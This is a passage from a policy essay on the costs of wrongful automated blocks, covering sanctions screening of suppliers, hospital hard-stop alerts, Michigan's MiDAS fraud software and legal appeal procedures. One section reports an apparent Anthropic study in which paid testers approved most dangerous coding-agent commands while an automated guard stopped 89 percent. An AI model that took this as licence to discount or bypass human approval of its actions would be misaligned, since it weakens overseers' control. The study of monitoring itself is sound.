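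Some of these sales may only be delayed, and the buyer can make them up once the valves arrive. Stock in the warehouse also helps. If the buyer has four weeks of valves, a three-week interruption doesn't stop the assembly line, but a six-week interruption stops it for two weeks. The harm from a block can therefore stay close to zero until the stock runs out and then rise suddenly, so anyone who measures it in the first week will find almost none.

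In a column for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat argue that their disaster results plausibly extend to other shocks that hit a single firm, such as a strike. A frozen payment is also such a shock, but it leaves the factory undamaged. The valve maker can ship again as soon as the buyer pays, unless it has sold the valves to someone else or dismissed the people who make them. A flooded factory needs repairs first, so the disaster results probably overstate the harm from a short block, but they are a closer guide to one that lasts for months.

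Very few such losses would show up in national statistics. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) review the theory of when trouble at one firm can affect a whole economy, which depends on how the firm is connected to others. A maker of ventilator valves is too small to have that effect, but its exclusion could still leave several hospitals without machines.

### Lawful trade with sanctioned countries

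The four countries in *Broken Relationships* were not under broad sanctions, so sanctions themselves did not stop their exports. In a heavily sanctioned country, it is much harder to tell which losses come from the law and which come from banks that go further than the law requires.

Financial sanctions are a useful comparison. In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) followed the links between banks from 2021 to 2025, when governments imposed many new sanctions. Sanctioned banks lost direct correspondents, as intended, although they often kept some access through longer and more fragile chains of other banks. In countries where sanctions expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks also lost connections to Western networks, and Matvos and Neiman think de-risking is the likely explanation.

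A country under heavy sanctions usually trades less with the West, so a correspondent bank may drop a lawful bank there because few payments are left to process, rather than out of caution. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare banks with similar amounts of lawful business whose correspondents differed in how cautious they were.

Evidence on medicine and aid is weaker still, and consists mostly of accounts from the people affected. The case of the Iranian patients and their bandages, described earlier, shows how over-compliance can deprive patients of lawful treatment, but not how many patients are affected. Charities face the same risk, because correspondent banks also carry humanitarian payments. Charities' reports of delays can show where a payment stopped, but charities that have had no trouble have little reason to say so.

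Such accounts also tend to combine harm from the sanctions with harm from banks' over-compliance. Suppose a hospital in a sanctioned country receives 40 percent less of a drug than before. Part of the drop may come from the sanctions, for instance if the country earns less abroad and can afford fewer imports. Another part may come from banks that refuse payments for medicine that the law exempts. The refusal is the cause when the hospital has the money and a willing seller, but a more permissive bank would not help a hospital that could not pay. People who attribute the whole drop to over-compliance will expect too much from better screening, and those who attribute it all to the sanctions will see no reason to improve the screening.

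Governments could do more to discourage over-compliance, but they may have reasons to accept it. When banks refuse more business than the law requires, they put extra pressure on the sanctioned country, and the government doesn't have to write a broader law or pay to enforce one. Precise guidance on how much checking is enough would reassure honest banks, but it would also show sanctioned firms which checks they have to evade. Most of the harm also falls on people abroad, who cannot vote the government out.

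This reasoning has limits. A government that exempts medicine presumably wants the medicine to arrive, and a bank that refuses the payment overrides that decision. Over-compliance may also weaken sanctions in the long run. Sanctions are powerful because so many banks depend on the dollar and the euro, and Matvos and Neiman found that the lawful banks that lost Western links turned to alternatives, particularly the Chinese yuan. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the move to the yuan was minimal on average. So far, the strategic damage has been small enough for a government to overlook, though the excluded banks' customers suffered substantial harm.

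### From withdrawn banks to automated refusals

None of these studies covers a wrongful automated block. The correspondent banks withdrew on purpose, and the factories were shut by disasters. But the effects of losing a payment route or an essential part depend little on what caused the loss. An exporter without a working bank cannot collect its money, whether a compliance committee or software closed the connection. The findings about dependence and scarce substitutes should therefore apply to the valve supplier and its customer.

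It is also reasonable to expect a slow recovery. A foreign buyer who has found another supplier may not return as soon as the old one can accept payments again, and Borchert and colleagues expect that exporters will need time to rebuild their relationships. But their estimates mostly cover the period of the loss and do not show how quickly a firm recovers after it regains the link. An operator would need to know that to judge the value of a fast appeal.

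The two kinds of exclusion differ in the size of their effects. A firm in the Balkans that loses its route to foreign payments may lose most of its customers abroad at once, while a supplier blocked by one buyer's guard can still sell to everyone else. If the valve supplier earns 5 percent of its revenue from the ventilator maker, the block directly costs it at most about 5 percent of its revenue. The effects are closer in size when one customer buys most of what a firm makes, or when many customers rely on the same check.

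Correspondent banking is only a partial guide to the effects of a shared check. A few large banks dominated the business, and many of them reacted to the same fine, so local banks had trouble finding replacements. But each correspondent made its own decision, and some stayed. If purchasing agents shared one screening service, like the ten buyers in the earlier example, an error in it would lead them all to reject the same supplier, and its competitors would be free to take its orders. In *Broken Relationships*, firms did worst when they were the only ones in their industry to be cut off.

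Speed could make the harm larger or smaller. Correspondent banks withdrew over several years after 2014, which gave some local banks time to look for others. An updated screening list could cut a supplier off from all its customers overnight, and a purchasing agent that can find a replacement in seconds might move the order before anyone has checked the screening match. That protects the buyer but makes the supplier's loss more permanent. A shared screening service can also correct its mistake overnight, long before a warehouse runs out of valves. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

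An operator with good records could begin to estimate what a block does to lawful suppliers. A lawful supplier whose name scores just above the cut-off for an alert differs very little from one that scores just below it, except that the guard stops the higher-scoring supplier's payment. If the operator followed enough suppliers on both sides of the cut-off for a year and compared their orders, staff numbers and closures, the difference would be a fair estimate of the block's effect. The operator would need the suppliers' cooperation for some of these figures, and would have to tell the blocked suppliers that a check had stopped their payment.

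## Trials of hard stops and of human review

Doctors and nurses order drugs and tests through hospital software, which interrupts some orders with an alert. In medicine, a "hard stop" is an alert that either prevents the order altogether or lets it through only if somebody else agrees. The term is broader than "hard block" because some hard stops have an override. When the software blocks a prescription, researchers can check the patient's records to see what happened next.

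### The warfarin trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who prescribed both, but some went ahead anyway. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a stronger measure in a randomised trial published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how the measure worked and why the trial ended early in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

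From August 2006, 985 clinicians at two hospitals received a new alert, while 986 continued with the phone call. The new software blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. The alert labeled the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. In that case, the clinician could phone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection. Strom's team called this a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the override was deliberately inconvenient.

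After 57 percent of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the other group, the same was true of 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions when the software recorded that the alert would have appeared. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end. The researchers called not reordering the "desired response", which counts every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

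The researchers also checked each month for patients who had gone without a drug because of the alert, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from half the clinicians might be unethical.

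Of the 52 patients involved in the alerts, four (about 8 percent) missed treatment they needed. With so few patients, the true share could be from 2 to 19 percent. None of the four had an infection or clot that the researchers could trace to the delay, so the harm was a period of avoidable risk.

This is unusually direct evidence that a block can do harm even when it works as designed. The software identified the right drugs and the right patients, and the danger of combining the drugs is real. But the hospital's rule allowed the antibiotic in urgent cases, which the software could not identify. Strom's team knew which drug each patient had missed and for how long, whereas researchers studying excluded suppliers have to infer how a block harmed them.

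The random assignment shows that the alert changed prescribing. The link to the four delays is less certain because it depends on the researchers' reading of the records. The trial also does not show that the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not count bleeds among patients who received both drugs. They counted wrongful blocks but not misses, which is the reverse of usual practice in compliance.

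### Where hard stops have helped

Most studies of hard stops are more favourable. In 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Hard stops did better than soft ones in three of four direct comparisons. But no study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so we can't tell from the review how common delays like those in Philadelphia are.

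*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only about ten reported on patients' health. Randomised trials found improvements less often (8 of 13) than studies with weaker designs (50 of 56). The warfarin trial counts as one of the 58 improvements because clinicians did change what they prescribed.

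Several US hospitals have used hard stops to prevent unnecessary tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Up to 15 percent of healthy adults carry it, and the most sensitive test cannot distinguish carriers from people with an infection. A carrier whose diarrhoea comes from a laxative may therefore test positive and receive antibiotics they do not need.

Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues (2023), in *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, describe a hard stop on *C. difficile* test orders at five Michigan hospitals. It mainly refused tests for patients who had recently taken medicines that speed up the bowel, and the director of infection prevention or a deputy could override it. Test orders fell by 28 percent and recorded infections by 58 percent. The hospitals ran 248 tests after overrides,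 and 26 were positive. Some of those 26 patients may only have been carriers, but a block without an override would have delayed treatment for any who were ill.

The 58 percent figure probably overstates the benefit to patients. US hospitals report an infection when a test comes back positive, so a hospital that runs fewer tests records fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026), which tested both kinds of alert at one New York hospital, has the same problem. The hard stop quickly lowered the infection ratio, but the soft stop did not, even though for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. A wrongful block improves this measure, as it does Strom's "desired response".

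Following the patients who were refused a test gives better evidence. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) followed such patients at a North Carolina hospital where specialists could approve exceptions. The specialists refused 20 requests. None of those patients later needed treatment for the infection, and the only one tested again during the same stay was negative. *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* (Berg, Ayres and colleagues, 2023) examined two Pittsburgh hospitals where staff reviewed every order and cancelled 217. The cancellations delayed diagnosis for two patients, and the delay harmed neither of them.

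The cancelled tests seem to have done less harm than the blocked prescriptions mainly because the patients could wait for the test. The Pittsburgh hospitals encouraged doctors to consider starting treatment before the result came back. In other cases the diarrhoea stopped before anyone reviewed the order, so the patient no longer needed the test. A patient who goes without warfarin, however, is unprotected against blood clots until somebody notices.

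The warfarin alert had two overrides, so having an override does not explain the difference. Overrides still mattered in North Carolina, where specialists approved 33 of the 53 requests they reviewed. Without an override, the rule would have refused those 33 tests, which a specialist considered justified.

The ventilator maker's payment is like the test while the buyer still has valves in stock, and like the warfarin once they run out.

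### Paid testers and dangerous commands

Overrides and escalation only work if the person who decides examines the case. Anthropic tested whether people do this with coding agents before making auto mode, its guard for Claude Code, the default on most plans. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who each worked through a coding session and approved or refused the agent's commands. Once in each session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

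The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the guard stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's rate stayed the same.

The testers also added little to the guard, stopping only six of the 116 commands it let through. If either could have blocked a command, the combined block rate would have been 89.6 percent, so reviewing every prompt would have taken a lot of work for almost no extra safety.

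Developers may be more careful with their own work than the testers were in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was measuring their response to a dangerous command. Anthropic makes the guard, so it had an interest in the result. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it leaves out wrongful blocks.

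Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

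If a payment reviewer were as inattentive as the testers, requesting a review could be worse than paying without one. In the earlier valve example, paying without a review has an expected cost to everyone of $180,000, and a fairly reliable instant review lowers this to about $41,000. A reviewer who approved 86 percent of violations, as the testers did, would lower it only to about $156,000, even if they never refused a lawful payment. If the review also delayed the payment, at a tenth of the cost of a full block, the expected cost would rise to about $202,000.

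### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They evidently do push back when they see a whole plan, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents.

A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, while a single command may make sense only to someone who remembers the previous twenty. Plans also come up less often than commands. But Anthropic did not test whether users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, and the 39 percent is not evidence that they would, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another design.

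A purchasing agent's equivalent of a plan would be a list of the suppliers it intends to pay this month, with amounts and reasons. A manager might notice that the list has no valve supplier, which would be much harder to notice from individual payment requests.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier account of auto mode, its engineers accepted that the feature could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The test with paid reviewers shows how well people perform when approval has become a habit, so a careful reviewer with few cases could do much better.

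### Alert fatigue in medicine

Doctors have had the same problem with prescribing software for decades. According to the Yale review, alerts appear on 6 to 8 percent of orders, and clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95 percent of those alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that people who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to the important ones.

A high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue, because many alerts are irrelevant and doctors are right to dismiss them. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue in a measurable way. It recommends looking for a significant and lasting fall in the share of alerts to which people respond appropriately. The paid testers' results come close to meeting that definition, since the correct response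 was always to refuse and their rate of doing so fell from 17 to 5 percent. The decline in the warfarin trial is harder to interpret, because some of the clinicians who reordered the drug may have been right.

The right remedy depends on why reviewers ignore alerts. If they ignore all kinds equally, showing them fewer may help. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors wrongly dismissed warnings about drug interactions more often than other warnings, although they dismissed some other kinds more often overall. Those doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, removing some of the warnings could let dangerous prescriptions through, while explaining the risk more clearly might prevent them.

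A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, included in Bell and colleagues' review, showed doctors alerts only for drug interactions that were high-risk for their patients. The rate of high-risk combinations fell by 12 percent. Four of the units had no such alerts before the trial, so the improvement did not come only from removing irrelevant alerts.

### How many reviewers a guard needs

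Whether reviewers have time to look properly depends partly on how many cases they get and how long each takes. Suppose a company's guard escalates 120 payments a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. The reviews would take 30 hours, and a reviewer with six hours a day for these cases can decide 24 of them.

| Reviewers | Cases decided per day | Backlog after 20 working days | Wait for a new case |
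|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 480 | 5 working days |
| 5 | 120 | None if nobody is ever absent | Same day |
| 6 | 144 | None | Same day |

With four reviewers, the backlog grows by 24 cases a day. With five, each day that one of them is ill adds 24 cases that the team never has time to clear. A sixth reviewer lets the team catch up the next day. Real alerts also arrive unevenly, so even six people will sometimes have a queue.

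A manager with four reviewers could remove the backlog by cutting the time spent on each case from 15 minutes to 12. The company's reports would show that the queue was gone, but probably not any extra mistakes the reviewers made. Using better evidence to rule out false alerts is a safer way to save time. In Huyut's test of sanctions screening, comparing dates of birth removed 82 percent of the false alerts. If checking suppliers' registration numbers removed the same share, and nearly all the alerts were false, about 22 cases a day would remain, which one person could just about handle.

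The review schedule can matter more than the number of reviewers. In Pittsburgh, a team of 12 reviewed about 12 orders a day, between 1 and 3 p.m. An order placed at 3:30 p.m. on Monday waited until Tuesday afternoon for a decision, and the laboratory ran the test on Wednesday morning. Hiring more reviewers for the same hours would not have shortened that wait.

### When asking a human helps

Escalation works best when it is rare. In North Carolina, 85 orders broke the testing rules over about seven months, or fewer than three a week. The specialists approved 62 percent of the requests they saw and refused the rest, which suggests they were judging each case. The paid testers, by contrast, faced dozens of prompts in a single session.

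The reviewer also needs information that the guard lacked. The Pittsburgh staff read the patient's chart and, if necessary, talked to the bedside nurse. A compliance officer who sees only two similar names can do little more than guess again. For the valve payment, the officer needs the supplier's registration papers to tell whether the payment is lawful. The officer also needs to know that no other approved firm makes the part, because that affects how quickly the decision has to be made.

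Someone who can get this information may still lack the authority to use it. The Pittsburgh reviewers judged that 429 orders failed the criteria, but they cancelled only half. They approved 116 because the doctor disagreed and 96 because they couldn't reach the doctor. At the ventilator maker, the purchasing manager understands the urgency but cannot release the payment. The compliance officer can release it, but may be blamed for missing a violation and not for a stopped assembly line. An officer in that position has the same reason to over-block as the company does, so escalation may just confirm the guard's refusal.

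Finally, reviewers have to answer requests for an exception before the harm occurs. A Massachusetts hospital ran its hard stop on *C. difficile* tests only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays and included a link to a chat with the doctors who could approve an exception (Rader, Philip and colleagues, 2026, whose abstract appears under the mistaken title *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*). In just over a year, the hard stop blocked orders 432 times and the hospital ran 79 tests, of which 20 were positive.

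That hospital let the tests through at night and on weekends, which it could do because an unnecessary test does limited damage. A company can't suspend sanctions screening outside office hours, but it can screen earlier. The ventilator maker's guard first checked the supplier on the day the payment was due. If the agent had submitted the invoice for checking when it arrived, perhaps 30 days before, a five-day queue would not have delayed the payment.

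### When overrides become routine

A sceptic could reply that any override will soon become a habit, and that a block people can click through offers no real protection. Good evidence supports this. Soft alerts failed in New York and North Carolina. Shallal and colleagues mention another hospital system where doctors needed the laboratory's approval for certain tests, but the laboratory approved every request, so the step took time without involving any judgement.

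Removing the override does not necessarily solve the problem, because people also evade hard stops. In one study that the Yale team reviewed, staff avoided a chemotherapy form because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to avoid triggering a hard stop. In North Carolina, 38 percent of the orders that broke the rules bypassed the specialists. Unlike an override, which leaves a record of who approved the action and why, a false entry leaves a record that looks normal. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely.

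Making the override inconvenient discourages people who are short of time, whether or not they have a good reason to go ahead. In the warfarin trial, clinicians used the override in the alert window only seven times, so overriding did not become routine, but four patients missed treatment they needed. A company would do better to ask for specific evidence, such as a registration number that differs from the one on the sanctions list. A lawful supplier can provide that in minutes, and a reviewer can check it against a public register.

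Following up on evasions also seems to help. In North Carolina, a senior doctor emailed many of the clinicians who had avoided the specialists to ask why. Three of the 18 contacted had not known that they needed approval. The share of rule-breaking orders that avoided review fell from 53 percent in the first month to 33 percent in the sixth. The numbers are small and there was no comparison group, but approval was becoming harder to bypass, even though the specialists granted most requests.

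A high override rate can also mean that the rule is too broad. If reviewers correctly release all 50 blocks they examine on suppliers with a certain type of name, the company should change the matching rule instead of making overrides harder. To tell sound overrides from careless ones, it can audit a random sample of them, as it would with blocks. It can also occasionally insert a test case that the reviewer ought to refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did.

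## Legal procedures for contesting a block

Doctors in the hospital trials learned of a block at once and could phone someone with the authority to lift it. A blocked supplier is outside the company whose guard blocked it, so it depends on whatever procedure the law or that company provides. A useful procedure must include notice of the block, reasons specific enough to answer, a human or independent judge, a deadline for the decision, and a remedy for the loss. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people faced automated accusations with most of these protections missing or years late.

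### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called MiDAS decide who had committed benefit fraud. The software looked for claimants whose information did not match their employers' reports, according to Michigan Public (2015), and could then issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times its yearly average.

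A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned each week. Anyone who added up the two weeks could have seen the likely explanation, but MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin took a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

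Michigan's penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a disputed $2,000 led to a penalty of $8,000, plus interest. Government Technology reports that many of the accused owed tens of thousands of dollars and that the agency took money from their wages and tax refunds. They had a right to appeal, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so they could not appeal in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

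MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by the time the agency stopped using it to decide cases without human review. The state then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A wider review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of these, or 70 percent, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). The agency had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

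The 93 percent figure applies only to the first group of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that its later work also covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. That involvement evidently did not prevent a high error rate. None of the 44,000 reversals followed an appeal, so an operator that treated unappealed decisions as correct would have missed all of them.

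A time limit nearly made some of the mistakes permanent. The governor's office argued that state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old. Congressman Sander Levin replied that the US Department of Labor disagreed in cases where the state had not followed federal rules (Michigan Public, 2016). An agency needs some limit on old disputes, but it is unfair to enforce one against people who never received proper notice.

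In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep its reforms. A separate class action for compensation, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, lasted much longer. The agency had initially estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015. This left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. In July 2022 the same court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process.

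The legislature then set aside $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, as the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all class members would receive more than they had lost. That is an unusually good result, but the claimants were at most about 8 percent of the people affected, and the money came more than eight years after MiDAS stopped deciding cases alone.

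### Five existing procedures

The table compares what people can demand under five current sets of rules. Each has exceptions.

| Procedure | Notice | Reasons | Human or independent judge | Deadline | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | By the time the restriction begins | Facts, rule and use of automation | Qualified staff, then an outside body | Outside body: 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | Restoration; damages through the courts |
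| EU platform-to-business rules | With a restriction; 30 days before closure | Specific facts and grounds | Platform's complaint process, then a mediator | "Reasonable" time | Reinstatement; damages through the courts |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | When the organisation collects the data | Meaningful information about the logic | A human on request, then a regulator or court | One month to answer, or three for complex requests | Damages through the courts |
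| US sanctions delisting | None before the listing | Unclassified material, often redacted | The listing office, then a court | None | Removal from the list |
| UK account closure | 90 days | Specific explanation | The bank, then an ombudsman | Bank: normally 15 business days | Compensation from the bank |

The DSA comes closest to covering all five points. A user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. If Meta rejected Camille Hanson's appeal in Portugal without any human involvement, it probably did not comply. Rulings by out-of-court dispute settlement bodies do not bind the platform, and small platforms are exempt from the rules on complaints.

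The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects firms that sell to consumers through online marketplaces, but it may be repealed. The European Commission proposed the repeal in the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) of 17 June still included it. Lawmakers would also have to amend the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, because it borrows some of the regulation's definitions, according to Göhsl (2026) in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. Sellers would keep their rights under the DSA, but the DSA doesn't require 30 days' warning before a platform closes an account.

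Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 extended this protection to scores that one company supplies to another. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant who had a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency gave the applicant only general information about the score and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision,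 and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. By the same reasoning, a screening company that rates a self-employed supplier as high-risk may be making the decision itself if purchasing agents nearly always follow its ratings.

EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the Digital Omnibus would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Britain has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data but still requires them to offer a human review.

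People on a US sanctions list have much less protection. In a chapter of *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability* (Gordon, 2025), sanctions lawyer Erich Ferrari writes that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, freezes their assets without warning. They must then disprove allegations they may be unable to read, because OFAC sometimes blacks out nearly all of the supporting memo. Federal regulations provide for a written decision but set no deadline (eCFR). Ferrari told ACSS (2021), an association of sanctions specialists, that the process can take several years, with gaps of six to nine months between OFAC's questionnaires.

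Ferrari represents people who challenge their OFAC listings. In his experience, OFAC has denied about 90 percent of petitions that disputed the basis for a listing and has granted none since 2017, though there are no public figures to check this against. Courts defer heavily to the government on national security, so Xiaomi's quick victory over the Defense Department was exceptional.

In June, OFAC (2026) opened an online portal that asks for more information at the start to reduce the number of questionnaires. Listed people can also use it to request a list of the unclassified sources behind the decision. The portal may save time, but Troutman's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) points out that the legal test has not changed.

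British rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 require a bank to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, explain its reasons and tell the customer how to complain. The account stays open during the notice period, which gives a business time to find another bank. The rules, set out in HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), apply only to contracts made since they took effect. For older accounts, two months' notice is enough and the bank generally doesn't have to give reasons. Even under the new rules, a bank can close an account without notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to serious crime.

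### Why the valve supplier has none of these rights

Neither set of EU platform rules applies to the valve supplier, because it is not using a social media platform and it sells to a manufacturer instead of consumers. As a company, it also has no data protection rights under the GDPR, although a self-employed valve maker would. The British rules protect only a bank's own customer from losing an account, so they don't help someone waiting for that customer's payment. A bank and a larger business can also agree that the rules will not apply.

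The supplier also cannot petition for removal from the sanctions list, because it was never listed. OFAC (2026) tells people mistaken for a sanctioned person to contact its compliance hotline instead. OFAC has a simpler procedure for releasing money that a company has blocked and reported because of mistaken identity, but since August 2024 the *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024) have allowed only the company that blocked the money to use it. Anyone else has to apply for a licence. The supplier would therefore have to persuade the ventilator maker to correct the mistake on its behalf.

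The supplier can sue for its unpaid invoice, and may win the money with interest, unless the contract allows the buyer to withhold payment over a suspected sanctions match. A lawsuit would not help the hospitals waiting for ventilators, which have no part in any of these procedures. If software rejects a supplier before there is a contract, the supplier usually can't sue and may never learn that it was considered.

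This gap exists for good reasons. Private companies are generally free to choose their suppliers, and a duty to justify every choice would be expensive and lead to many lawsuits. But public buyers in the EU already have a limited version of that duty. For larger contracts, they must tell losing bidders why they lost and normally wait at least ten days before signing with the winner. A private buyer could tell a supplier when a compliance match, rather than price or quality, had ruled it out, and still choose freely.

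### Arguments against giving the blocked party a hearing

Giving reasons for a block can help people evade the rules. If a sanctioned company learned that its name had scored 86 against a cut-off of 85, it could change a letter and try again. A useful notice could omit the score, name the public sanctions entry, and ask for a registration number that the buyer can check in an official register. This would let an honest supplier answer in minutes while revealing little beyond what is already on the public list.

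Some reasons are harder to share, such as the pattern of payments that reveals a fraud. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that individuals can demand an explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

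US courts accept that OFAC cannot warn targets before freezing their assets, because the targets would move the money first. Ferrari, in the Gordon volume, finds that argument compelling but notes that it no longer applies once the assets are frozen. The argument is also weaker for an unpaid invoice, because the money is in the buyer's account and the supplier cannot move it.

The law sometimes forbids explaining a block. In Britain, it is generally an offence for a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion of money laundering if this could harm an investigation. US banks must also keep such reports secret from the people involved. This ban on "tipping off" protects investigations, but it applies to suspicion reports, not to every compliance block. A mistaken match with a public list often involves no report, so the buyer can usually tell the supplier about it.

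Even a secret block can have a deadline. A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can report it to the National Crime Agency and ask for permission to proceed. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to another 31 days, which a court can extend. The customer never gets to argue, but the deadlines keep the payment from staying blocked just because everybody has forgotten it. A company could similarly have a second reviewer check every block it must keep secret, without waiting for a complaint.

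Appeals also cost money. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates that Britain's account-closure rules will cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. It does not put a monetary value on the benefits to customers, so its figures do not show whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

Prohibited companies will appeal along with lawful ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 suppliers, the screen flagged about 100 lawful suppliers and 10 prohibited ones. Suppose all 110 appeal, each review costs $500, and the reviewer approves 10 percent of the prohibited suppliers and refuses 5 percent of the lawful ones. The reviews cost $55,000, and the one prohibited supplier that gets through costs $2 million. In return, 95 lawful suppliers get their business back.

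Appeals are therefore worthwhile if the average wrongful block costs all parties combined more than about $22,000. Blocking the valve supplier costs $500,000, but blocking a firm that sells cardboard boxes may cost far less than $22,000. If checking official registers cut wrongful approvals to 1 percent, the threshold would fall to about $2,700.

Operators can also limit repeated appeals without abolishing them. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who often make manifestly unfounded complaints, as YouTube has done. OFAC accepts a new petition after a refusal, but may reject it if it contains no new arguments or evidence.

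### An appeal with four days of valves left

Suppose the guard blocks the valve payment at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the ventilator maker has enough valves to last until 9 a.m. on Friday. The supplier will not send more until the payment arrives. The bank transfer and the delivery each take a day, so the payment has to go out by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

| Hour | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | The guard blocks the payment and notifies the purchasing manager, the compliance office and the supplier. |
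| 1 | The purchasing manager confirms that no other approved supplier exists and that the valves run out at hour 96. The case moves to the front of the queue. |
| 4 | The supplier sends its registration number, address and owners' names. |
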